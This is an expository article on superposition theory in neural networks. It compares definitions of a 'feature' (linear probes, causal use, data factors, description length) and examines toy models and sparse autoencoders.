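# How Feature Sets Are Defined and Identified in Superposition Theory

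## Features, directions and superposition: the background

In neural network research, superposition is the storage of more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, such as a photograph containing a dog or a passage being in Arabic script. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained network does from its internal workings. Researchers had hoped to find one meaning per neuron, but many neurons turned out to have several, and superposition was proposed as an explanation. Later theory covers how many features a layer can hold and how much they interfere with one another. All of that theory starts from a list of features, and where the list comes from is much less settled than what follows from it.

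### Activation vectors and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in numbers and outputs a new list of numbers, called the layer's activation vector, h, for that input. If the list has m entries, the layer has m dimensions, and h is a point in an m-dimensional space. In many layers, each entry is the output of one neuron. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and each token has its own activation vector at every layer.

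The entries of h are not labelled. The simplest guess is that each neuron represents one property, so that entry 17, for instance, is large whenever there is a dog. A more general guess is that each property has a direction, a vector w with m entries, and that h moves in the direction of w when the property is present. The single neuron is the special case where w has a one in one place and zeros everywhere else.

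Word embeddings supplied the classic evidence for directions. An embedding gives each word a vector, learned from the words that tend to appear around it. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) tested whether arithmetic on those vectors captures relations between words. Their best-known example, which they credit to earlier work, subtracts "man" from the vector for "king", adds "woman", and finds "queen" nearby, as one would expect if gender had its own direction, separate from royalty. They wrote nearly 20,000 such questions. The better of their two new methods correctly answered 55% of the semantic ones (capitals, currencies, family relations), under a strict rule that counted synonyms as errors. The search also excluded the words in the question, so it could never return "king" as the answer. The popular equation "king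 − man + woman = queen" is too strong, because the arithmetic only gives a vector near "queen".

When several properties are present at once, their contributions add. Let f_i be the value of feature i, zero when the feature is absent, and w_i its direction. With n features,

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_n w_n = Σ f_i w_i.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation of this kind linear. The term applies only to the step from feature values to h, so detecting a dog from the pixels of a picture can still be, and is, highly nonlinear.

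*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a direction in a real language model, a very small one with a 512-neuron layer. The direction tracks Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. It has sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity follows it most closely fires on a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone checking the neurons one at a time would have missed it. When the team subtracted the feature's contribution from h, the model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, which shows that the direction affected the output.

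### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron that fires on several unrelated things is polysemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether it was responding to something subtle that cats and cars share, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until the neuron fires strongly. The resulting images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element. In the small language model of Bricken and colleagues, one neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

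The individual coordinates of a word embedding have no reason to mean anything. If we apply an invertible linear map to all the vectors and undo it in the next layer's weights, every coordinate changes but the network computes exactly what it did before. This isn't true of layers with an activation function. ReLU, the most common activation function, acts on each coordinate separately, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero, so rotating the vectors first changes the result. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that features have some reason to line up with its coordinate axes, each of which corresponds to a neuron. It is therefore puzzling that features often don't line up with these axes.

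In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah's team found a clean car detector, activated by car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature was spread over a number of neurons that mostly detected dogs. They named this superposition. They argued that it saves the network a neuron, and that a later layer can still tell cars from dogs because the two rarely appear together. A space of m dimensions holds only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which causes some interference between features.

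Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition, though. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample in which two features lie on perpendicular axes that are then rotated by 45°. Both neurons now fire on both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and there is no superposition. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues add a case in which training favours polysemanticity. Their example has a single on-off neuron and four features, exactly one of which is present at a time, and each feature calls for a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires on only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires on two.

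### Three directions in a plane

Shi and colleagues work through a small example with three features in two dimensions. Each feature has an arrow of length one, and the three arrows start from the same point, 120° apart. A feature is read off by taking the inner product of h with the feature's arrow, w_i, which measures how far h reaches along that arrow. Two different arrows have an inner product of −1/2.

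Suppose only feature 1 is present, with value 1. Then h = w_1, and the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The last two readings are interference, which is the contribution that active features make to the readout of another feature because their directions overlap. Here a ReLU sets both negative readings to zero, which removes the interference and gives the exact answer (1, 0, 0). The ReLU output is also exact for any other positive value of feature 1.

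If features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, their arrows add up to the opposite of the third arrow. The readings are then 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the ReLU leaves (1/2, 1/2, 0), which has the right features at half their true strength. If all three features are equally present, the arrows cancel and h is zero. An input with no features also gives zero, so no procedure can tell from h which of the two inputs produced it.

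A decoder is a map that estimates the feature values from h. The decoder used above applies a linear map followed by a ReLU. Some decoders are purely linear, and would have given −1/2 for the two absent features. Others search for the smallest set of features that can account for h. Results that seem to contradict each other often assume different decoders.

The scheme is tolerable because the features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then another feature is active on only about 2% of the inputs where feature 1 is active, and the reading is exact on the rest. Two easily confused numbers describe sparsity. The activation probability p is the probability that a single feature is active, while k is the number of features active at once. With a thousand features and p = 0.01, k still averages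 about ten.

In matrix form the directions w_i are the columns of a matrix W with m rows and n columns, so that h = Wf. The readings are then WᵀWf, and the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the overlaps that cause interference. Papers do not agree on letters:

| Symbol | Meaning | Other notation |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of features | d in Shi and colleagues |
| m | number of dimensions of the layer | D in the largest autoencoder study described below |
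| f_i | value of feature i | x_i in Elhage and colleagues |
| w_i, W | direction of feature i; the matrix of all directions | d_i for a direction in Bricken and colleagues |
| p | probability that a feature is active | 1 − S in Elhage and colleagues |
| k | number of features active at once | |

### Where the idea came from

Neuroscientists used the sum Σ f_i w_i before it was applied to artificial networks. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* recounts the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's proposal that sensory neurons describe the world with as few of them active at a time as possible. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned this idea into an algorithm that described small patches of nature photographs as sums of learned patterns and penalised descriptions that used many patterns at once. The learned patterns were small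 oriented edges, much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. As a control, they built artificial images from components they had chosen, and the algorithm recovered those components even when they overlapped. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), covered the case of more patterns than input dimensions. The patterns are then no longer linearly independent, and selecting only the few needed for an image is no longer a purely linear operation.

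Compressed sensing, a field of applied mathematics, studies an easier half of the problem, in which the directions are known and only the values are unknown. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, showed that a list of n numbers, only k of them nonzero, can be recovered from roughly k log n random measurements. The method chooses, among all the lists that fit the measurements, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which a computer can find efficiently. So n can be far larger than m, the number of measurements. The method also works if the list is sparse only in some other fixed basis, but the recovery algorithm needs that basis as input, and a trained network does not come with it.

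In "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the five features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, the network represented all of them, arranged as a regular pentagon. Because the researchers had chosen the features, they could see the superposition, and they knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of it in a neural network.

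The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, has been the usual tool for identifying features in networks where nobody has chosen them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it directly to the sparse-coding tradition. An SAE is a small extra network trained on the activation vectors of the network under study. Its first layer, with a ReLU, turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers, and its second layer rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions, called the dictionary. Training penalises both rebuilding error and activity in the long list, so most of the list's entries are zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to small language models, as did *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and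 colleagues, 2024) then applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. These papers tend to call the units of an SAE "features", but "latents" is safer because whether a unit matches a feature of the network still has to be established. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 finding that gives more reason for care, which is that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

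### A count needs a list

In a toy model, the researcher chooses the number of features, n. For trained networks, Elhage and colleagues write, "we have no ground truth for what the features are". Even the definition of a feature is disputed. This uncertainty causes problems for quantities that look like simple measurements.

In the sheet-of-paper example, suppose the only data are recorded activation vectors, each lying along one of the three arrows. Two descriptions reconstruct every vector perfectly. The first has three features in two dimensions, which overlap in direction but are never active together. The second has two features, the horizontal and vertical coordinates, which are often active together but don't interfere because they are at right angles. Only the first description involves superposition. Preferring it requires believing, on grounds other than reconstruction error, that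 real features are sparse or never negative.

Dictionaries trained on a full-scale model also give different feature counts. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the same layer of the same model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average. Excluding latents that never fired in a sample of ten million tokens leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million candidate features. The researchers set each dictionary's size in advance and describe their suite of features as incomplete, so none of these figures is n, the number of features in the layer. Interference also depends on which features are listed, because it is a sum over the overlaps between their directions. Calculating capacity requires the same list, along with how often each feature is active and which features are active together.

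## Definitions of a feature, tested on hard cases

Researchers have proposed at least seven definitions of a feature. The definitions mostly agree on easy properties, such as "contains a cat" and "contains a car" for a picture, but disagree on odder ones. These include "cat plus car", the sum of the two; a chemical structure that a protein-folding network relies on but no human understands; and a property that someone can decode from an untrained network with random weights.

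Part of the disagreement is only verbal. Philosophers distinguish a representation's content, such as there being a dog, from its vehicle, the part of the system that carries it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), following an argument by Williams, traces some confusion to the use of "feature" for both. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit components among the things papers call features. Using "feature" for the content and "feature direction" for the vehicle removes this ambiguity, but it doesn't settle which contents count as features.

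### Three definitions from 2022

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions:

- a feature is any function of the input;
- a feature is a property that humans can understand;
- a feature is a property "which a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing".

"Toy Models of Superposition" rejects defining a feature as any function of the input, since that would include too much. The same features, such as curves at particular angles, recur across vision networks, which the paper takes as a hint that these functions are special. Cat and car also seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" do not.

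Most people share that intuition, but it is surprisingly hard to justify from the activation vectors. Let s = f_cat + f_car be the sum and d = f_cat − f_car the difference. Then

f_cat w_cat + f_car w_car = s · (w_cat + w_car)/2 + d · (w_cat − w_car)/2.

The two sides are equal for every input, so a layer that represents cat and car also represents their sum, s, and difference, d, along two other directions. Although we built s out of cat and car, f_cat = (s + d)/2, so cat is just as much a mixture of s and d. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Bereska and Gavves, defines features as the units that cannot be disentangled into simpler factors. This definition has the same problem, because applying it requires already knowing which factors are the simple ones.

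Elhage and colleagues rejected the human-understanding definition for the opposite reason, that it excludes too much. If AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, identified a chemical structure that matters for folding, people might not understand it at first, and it would be odd to deny that the structure was a feature until they did. The definition also includes too much, a defect they do not mention. People can easily understand "the number of cats and cars in the picture", so the definition counts this mixture as a feature.

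Even so, newer definitions still rely on human concepts. In the survey by Shi and colleagues, features that are properties of data come from "interpretable maps" on the inputs. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure that is associated with a concept, predicts it, and is causally relevant to it. The protein structure can't be a feature in this sense until somebody has a concept to associate with it.

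The remaining definition, based on large networks, is the one Elhage and colleagues had in mind while writing their paper. They call it "slightly circular" but don't explain why. One circularity is that we need a prior view about which properties are single to decide whether a neuron is dedicated to one property or a mixture of several.

### How large is sufficiently large?

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, object that nobody knows when a network is "sufficiently large". In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues compare their definition to the epsilon-delta definitions of calculus. Something is a feature if it gets its own neuron at some model size. To test this, we would have to fix the architecture, the training data, and how closely a neuron's activity must match the property. We would also have to put a number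 on "reliably", such as a matching neuron in 95% of training runs. None of these choices is obviously right, and whether a property counts as a feature could depend on them.

Which properties count as features also depends on whether a property needs a neuron at just one network size or more, or at every size beyond some point. Suppose that a network has a dog neuron, and that a network ten times larger has neurons for greyhounds, poodles and terriers instead. If a feature must keep its neuron at every larger size, dog is not a feature. If one size is enough, then dog and greyhound are both features, as is every finer division that any network has a neuron for.

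Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, presses this point in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, and whether, if "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple, one is simpler than the other. Smith also cites Leo Gao's remark that a sparse autoencoder with enough latents could learn a direction for each data point. The large-network definition doesn't rule out a similar result, in which each neuron represents a single training example and every property on the list is like "being training example 4,017".

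Endless splitting wouldn't necessarily contradict the theory. Elhage and colleagues often imagine an infinite number of features whose importance, meaning their weight in the training loss, shrinks towards zero. As the network grew, any given feature would eventually get its own neuron, although a large fraction of all features could remain in superposition at any size. But n would then be infinite, so we could count only the features above some threshold of importance.

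Whether "cat plus car" counts as a feature depends on the training task. An image classifier with separate labels for cats and cars gains little from a neuron for the sum once it has neurons to spare. A driving system that must brake for both might well have one, and we'd probably call it an obstacle detector and count it as a feature. The unknown protein structure counts if separately trained networks all end up with a neuron for it. A more serious limitation, acknowledged in the footnote, is that the definition doesn't help with features that researchers have only hypothesised about or observed in superposition, which are the features that superposition theory is about.

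### Properties that a linear probe can decode

A more practical definition, which doesn't require imagining another network, is that a property is a feature of a layer if a linear probe can read it off the layer's activation vector h. A linear probe is a vector r whose inner product with h estimates the property. Researchers who use linear probes rely on some version of this definition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives exact versions for properties that are either present (f = 1) or absent (f = 0).

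The weak version only requires r · h to be larger for every input with the property than for any input without it, so that a flat boundary separates the two groups. Hänni and colleagues show that this can be useless to the network. Two properties may each be separable while "both are present" is not, even after a further layer of neurons, because the gap between the groups can be arbitrarily small. They therefore work with a stricter version in which a single r must satisfy

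|r · h(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x,

where ε is the permitted interference and r may include a constant term. They contrast it with the version in "Toy Models of Superposition", where a ReLU follows the linear map and only the average error has to be small.

Both versions count "cat plus car" as a feature. If r_cat reads cat to within ε and r_car reads car to within ε, then r_cat + r_car reads their sum to within 2ε. The protein structure is a feature if some r reads it, but finding that r by training a probe requires examples labelled with the property, and people can't label a property that nobody has recognised.

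Random networks pose a more worrying problem. Hänni and colleagues take n binary features, of which at most k are active at once, and feed them, one per input coordinate, into a single untrained layer of m ReLU neurons with weights drawn from a normal distribution. They prove that if the layer is wide enough, then with overwhelming probability a linear probe can read the AND of every pair of features to within ε. With a thousand input features, that makes 499,500 new properties. The required width grows like 1/ε², multiplied only by powers of log n.

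The probe for a pair such as "is in French" and "mentions a dog" is simple to build. Each neuron has one random weight from French and one from dog. The probe takes the average output of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the average output of those whose weights have opposite signs.

If only French is active, a neuron's dog weight doesn't affect its output. The same-sign and opposite-sign groups both average about 0.40 (for weights with variance one), so the probe reads about zero. If both properties are active, the two weights reinforce each other in the same-sign group, which averages about 0.80, and partly cancel in the opposite-sign group, which averages about 0.33. The difference of 0.47 shows that both properties are present, and rescaling turns it into a 1. Other active features add noise and change the scale, but the noise averages out over many neurons.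 A probe for another pair of properties would use the same neurons but group them differently.

The theorem shows that once two properties are available as inputs, a random layer makes their conjunction readable, whether or not anything later uses it. It doesn't show that a random network can detect French in raw text, because the layer's inputs already include French and dog. The theorem is also asymptotic, so it doesn't give the number of neurons needed for a thousand features in practice, and it covers only binary features with k held fixed.

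Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain a puzzling observation by Marks (2024), that probes on language models can pick up the XOR ("one or the other but not both") of arbitrary pairs of concepts. XOR equals f_1 + f_2 − 2(f_1 AND f_2), which is a linear combination of quantities that a probe can already read. They conclude that a successful probe may be poor evidence that a model uses a concept, and that the same caution applies to the features found by sparse autoencoders. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) cautions that networks trained on the all-pairs AND task need not use the mechanism in the theoretical constructions.

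One could consistently say that a layer represents half a million conjunctions, even though nearly all of them are unused. But counts of features would then mostly measure how much random mixing a layer does.

### Variables that the network uses

The natural fix is to require that the network use the property. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, researchers at Apollo Research distinguish features of the activations, which help explain a layer's statistics, from features of the model, which "the model's own computations make use of". The idle ANDs fail this test because no later computation uses them. The protein structure passes if it helps determine the predicted fold, whether or not anyone understands it.

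Researchers usually test whether a network uses a direction by changing the activation vector h along that direction and observing the output. This test alone can't exclude "cat plus car" either, because adding w_cat + w_car to h makes the network behave as if there were more cat and more car. Any combination of directions that affect the output will generally affect it too.

A better definition has to account for what reads the layer. A neuron in the next layer with input weight vector v responds to v · h. If v · w_cat and v · w_car are equal, that neuron responds to the sum and doesn't distinguish cats from cars. Another neuron in the same network might respond only to cats, so the definition may give different lists of features for neighbouring circuits.

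Interventions can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing activations along a subspace can produce the intended behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. The experimenter then wrongly concludes that the network ordinarily uses that subspace.

It is unclear how well features can be identified without studying later layers. In the comments on Apollo's post "Activation space interpretability may be doomed", a reader argued that structure in the activations can in principle be detected from the activations alone. The reply was that structure can be present without the model using it. The authors agreed that they had no conclusive argument, and said this was why the title didn't say "is doomed".

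### Factors behind the data

Features can also be defined as properties of the world instead of the network. Researchers on disentangled representations want each coordinate of a representation to match one factor of variation in the data, such as an object's lighting or rotation. Elhage and colleagues trace this research programme to a position paper by Bengio and colleagues. Under this definition, a feature is a latent variable, a quantity that helped generate the input but is not observed directly.

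Victor Veitch defends a version of this in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*. He defines concepts as factors that one can change in isolation to affect a language model's output. Swapping "king" for "queen" changes only sex, and swapping English for French changes only the language. He says explicitly that such concepts need not have any special status for the model.

This definition does separate cat and car from their mixtures. Suppose that cats and cars appear independently, each either present or absent. If their sum s is 1, their difference d must be 1 or −1, and if s is 0 or 2, d must be 0. So s and d are not independent, even though cat and car are. The AND of French and dog also fails the definition, because it can't change while French and dog are both held fixed. Real properties are often correlated, however, so independence can't be the whole definition.

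Veitch also connects the definition to directions. People have used "linear representation" to mean that word pairs such as king and queen differ by parallel vectors, that a linear probe works, or that adding a vector steers the output. These three meanings are equivalent for language models that produce probabilities with a softmax, given an inner product that makes freely variable concepts perpendicular. Veitch imposes this perpendicularity as a requirement. If there are more than m freely variable concepts, as superposition theory supposes, no inner product can make all of them exactly perpendicular.

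Some plausible features are not properties of the world. Smith gives the example of a loop counter, a variable that records how many times a procedure has run. It has a clear function inside a program but corresponds to nothing in the program's input. If a network has variables like this, they are not factors behind the data, however much the network depends on them.

### The shortest description

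In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic suggested defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". They write the recorded activation vectors as a table of sparse feature values multiplied by a dictionary of directions, and count the information needed to store both. A larger dictionary takes more information to store, but it usually makes the values sparser, so they take less. The features are those in the factorization with the lowest total.

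Cat and car are also better features than their mixtures under this definition. Suppose each appears independently in 1% of pictures and each value is encoded separately. Recording cat and car then takes about 0.16 bits per picture, while recording their sum and difference takes about 0.30, because the sum and difference contain overlapping information. The result depends on the data. If cats only ever appeared next to cars, a single feature for the pair would take fewer bits than two. The protein structure counts as a feature here if it saves bits, whether or not a human can interpret it.

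Sparsity alone is not enough to define a feature set. A dictionary with one direction per input is as sparse as possible, with k = 1, but it is as long as the data it is supposed to summarise. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), which applies description length to sparse autoencoders, also reports cases where the sparsest description is not the shortest and the shortest gives more intuitive features.

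The group at Anthropic tested their definition on synthetic data made by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. Dictionaries with the true number of features gave the best trade-offs between information and reconstruction error. The group wrote that the same pattern in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find. The measure depends on an arbitrary choice of code, which they expected to revise. It also describes the activations without accounting for what the network does with them, so the Apollo objection applies fully.

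The verdicts of all seven definitions on the test cases are:

| A feature is … | Cat, car | Cat plus car | Unknown protein structure | AND from a random layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any function of the input | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a property humans understand | yes | yes | not yet | yes |
| what large networks give a neuron | yes, unless it splits | if the task groups them | if networks agree on it | not merely by being readable |
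| what a linear probe can decode | yes | yes | yes, but hard to test | yes |
| what the network causally uses | if later layers read them | if later layers read the sum | if it affects the prediction | no |
| a factor behind the data | yes | no | if it plays a part in folding | no |
| part of the shortest description | yes | if they usually co-occur | if it saves bits | if the pair is common enough |

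The data-factor definition gives answers closest to what most people would want, but it is among the hardest to apply to a language model because nobody has a list of the factors underlying internet text.

### The strong feature hypothesis

A further claim is that features are all a layer contains. Smith calls this the strong feature hypothesis and thinks that much research assumed it without stating it. Smith uses "atom" for a direction and reserves "feature" for what the direction might stand for.

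Smith distinguishes a weak linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Smith separates both from the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction has a single meaning, which a human can understand in isolation. If the strong hypothesis and the monosemanticity assumption are both true, a large enough catalogue of directions completely describes the network.

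Elhage and colleagues raised the idea of checking a model for safety by going through a complete catalogue of its features to confirm that nothing dangerous was there. Templeton's group at Anthropic believed their dictionaries were orders of magnitude short of a complete set, but *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that they gave no precise account of what a complete set would be.

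Smith accepts superposition and the weak hypothesis but argues against the rest. The dog-and-greyhound puzzle counts against monosemanticity because it suggests that the world has no natural division into simple concepts for a network to copy. Adding directions to a catalogue may even make it worse, for example if it then lists every combination of colour and shape instead of listing colours and shapes separately. The loop counter is a variable that has a function but no meaning in terms of the input. A direction's meaning may also vary with its use. In a study of how small language models handle relative clauses, Smith found directions that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Across the whole dataset, however, many of them seemed to have a more specific role on the examples that activated them most.

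The argument against the strong linear hypothesis comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can represent something tacitly, by being disposed to behave in the right way, without an internal item that stands for it. Suppose a chess player chooses moves by consulting a mental picture of the board. The player still has to choose a move on the mental board, which is the same problem again. The explanation must eventually reach a mechanism that does the right thing without consulting a further representation.

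Smith's main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. If it chooses move A over move B because of a search 200 moves deep, there may be no place inside it that represents the reason. The example is weaker than it looks because AlphaZero's search is a separate program that calls the network repeatedly. It shows that a whole system can represent something tacitly, but leaves open whether a single activation vector contains anything besides features. Smith says in a footnote that a literal tree search inside a language model's weights would be fairly surprising, and offers the case only as a clear proof that tacit representation exists.

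Tacit representation bears directly on n. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that a dictionary trained on Claude had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighbourhood has perhaps a hundred of these. He inferred that at least two orders of magnitude more features remained to be found. According to Smith, arguments of this kind work only if the network must have a direction for each thing it knows.

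One commenter on the essay doubted that any existing technique could distinguish between the strong hypothesis being false and it being true with features that humans can't interpret. Smith answered that a structure that had a clear function but didn't fit the one-direction-per-feature model would count against the hypothesis, and cited work on features that need more than one dimension. Another commenter thought that the ordinary neuron layers of a language model were already a straightforward counterexample, and Smith partly agreed. A third defended directions, arguing that whenever a network has to make a yes-or-no decision, some direction must cross the decision boundary. That argument makes some directions likely, but it supports only the weak hypothesis.

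Smith also told commenters that the strong hypothesis seems to predict a set of true features that a wide enough or well-tuned sparse autoencoder should converge on. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had found evidence of this, even in toy models. That is in some tension with Anthropic's 2023 experiment on synthetic data, in which the correct dictionary size stood out. However, that experiment used a different dictionary-learning method, and its data came from a fixed list of sparse features.

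In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong", and that the field had largely moved away from the view. He now thought that the regress had always been fatal to versions that include monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a concept feature, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This seems to be a sound objection to using features to explain understanding. It is a much weaker objection to the modest claim that layers store many of their intermediate results along overlapping directions. Smith still considers a version without the human meanings more defensible, though he doubts that too.

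### The case for provisional definitions

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was probably important not to settle on a definition of a feature too early. They cited *Proofs and Refutations* by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, in which a class trying to prove a formula about polyhedra keeps finding counterexamples, and learns what the theorem is about by repeatedly revising its definition of "polyhedron".

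Olah, one of the paper's authors, made the same case in 2024 when he revised its definition of a linear representation. He thought the original conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He considered linear behaviour the deeper of the two, and changed the definition to allow features with several dimensions. He wasn't at all confident that the new version would last either, but argued that imperfect theories can still be productive and that better definitions come with better understanding.

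The history partly supports him, since researchers found the Arabic-script direction, for example, without an agreed definition of a feature. But a claim is hard to refute when its terms are undefined. Smith complained in the comments that the feature hypothesis had often been left vague, and that one can always rescue it by making "feature" even vaguer.

Hänni and colleagues give one exact definition but treat it as provisional. They prove their theorems about it, then list the choice of definition among the paper's limitations, along with the possibility that their whole view of neural computation is "thoroughly confused".

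## How toy models specify their features in advance

A toy model avoids the dispute over definitions because its input is already a list of feature values. The input is n random numbers, so nobody has to work out which properties of a text or picture the network represents. Elhage and colleagues describe these numbers as the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. They take their preferred definition of a feature, a property that a large enough network would represent with its own neuron, and assume that such a network has already extracted the features. The small network then has to compress the n numbers into m dimensions and reconstruct them.

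### The 2022 model, step by step

The researchers first choose the number of features, n, and draw each feature's value, f_i, independently. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each feature can have its own p, but the researchers mostly use one value for all of them. With five features and p = 0.05, about 77% of inputs contain no features, 20% contain exactly one, and 2% contain more than one.

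The network compresses the list to h = Wf, which has m entries. It then attempts a reconstruction,

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b),

where b is a list of n learned constants called biases. Each column of W is used twice, once to write a feature into h and once to read it out. Elhage and colleagues tie the two together so that there is no ambiguity about which direction belongs to which feature. They include the ReLU because a real network applies an activation function when it computes with its features. The bias lets the network output a feature's average value (here p/2) if it doesn't represent that feature, and a negative bias can also remove small amounts of interference.

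Suppose a toy model represents five features as directions of length one arranged in a regular pentagon, and only feature 1 is present, with value 0.8. The readings are 0.8 for feature 1, about 0.25 for its two neighbours, and about −0.65 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings but leaves the neighbours' readings, for a total squared error of 0.12. With a bias of −0.25 on every output, the ReLU removes the neighbours' readings too, and the output for feature 1 falls to 0.55. The network now underestimates feature 1, but the total squared error drops to 0.06.

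Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σ I_i (f_i − f̂_i)²,

summed over features and inputs. The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. In one experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, each feature was worth 0.7 times the one before it, so an error on the tenth feature cost about 4% as much as the same error on the first.

### What the set-up stipulates

Before training starts, the researchers have fixed:

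- how many features there are;
- which properties they are, since feature i is coordinate i of the input and nothing else is a candidate;
- how often each is active, what values it takes, and that it is independent of the rest;
- how much each is worth;
- that each is a single number stored along a single direction;
- that success means recovering exactly these coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues defend three of their assumptions. They make features sparse because most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog head, and most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. They make features outnumber dimensions because a model could usefully represent so many things, such as every species, every manufactured object, and every person ever mentioned in writing. Language models contain information about even modestly prominent people, and presumably about more of them than the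 models have neurons. They let feature importance vary because a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds, while other features barely change its performance.

These reasons are sensible, but they all rely on a list of properties that people already find natural. "Does not refer to Martin Luther King" is also a property, and it holds for nearly every token, so sparsity depends partly on how we write the list. The argument about famous people similarly depends on the assumption that a model needs a feature for each person it has learned about, which advocates of tacit representation deny.

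Elhage and colleagues defend their remaining assumptions less. In a footnote, they call the uniform distribution of values "arbitrary" and say that an exponential or power law would also be very natural. They assume independence as part of the case where all features are identical, which they study first because it is easier to reason about. Independence is not one of their three main assumptions, and they relax it later in the paper. They list the effect of dependence among their open questions.

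The choice of loss strongly affects which features the network learns. A layer that represents cat and car also represents their sum and difference. If we remove the ReLU from the toy model and make all features equally important, the loss is the squared distance between f and f̂, which doesn't change when the axes are rotated. Because the features are independent and have equal variance, the network does just as well by keeping any m perpendicular mixtures of them as by keeping m of the features themselves. Unequal importance removes this equivalence, and so does the ReLU, which acts on each original coordinate separately and can't output a negative value of "cat minus car".

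### Known features, conditional results

The reward for all this stipulation is that the researchers can check the answer. Every column of W has a label, so after training they can look at its length to see whether the network represents that feature (about one if it does, about zero if not). They can also measure how much the other features intrude on it, with the sum

Σ_{j≠i} (ŵ_i · w_j)²,

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length one. The sum is zero for a feature that is perpendicular to all the others. For three arrows 120° apart it is 0.5, and for the regular pentagon it is 1.5. A value of one or more means that some group of other features can activate the readout as strongly as the feature itself.

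The researchers therefore know which features went into the network. They didn't specify the arrangement of directions that training produces, such as the pentagon, so that arrangement is a real finding. This makes the experiment a good existence proof that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can put features in superposition. But the finding applies to a small network whose inputs consist of sparse, independent, one-dimensional features and whose task is to recover them. It doesn't show whether language has an underlying list of such features, and it isn't independent evidence that real features outnumber dimensions, because the researchers chose both numbers.

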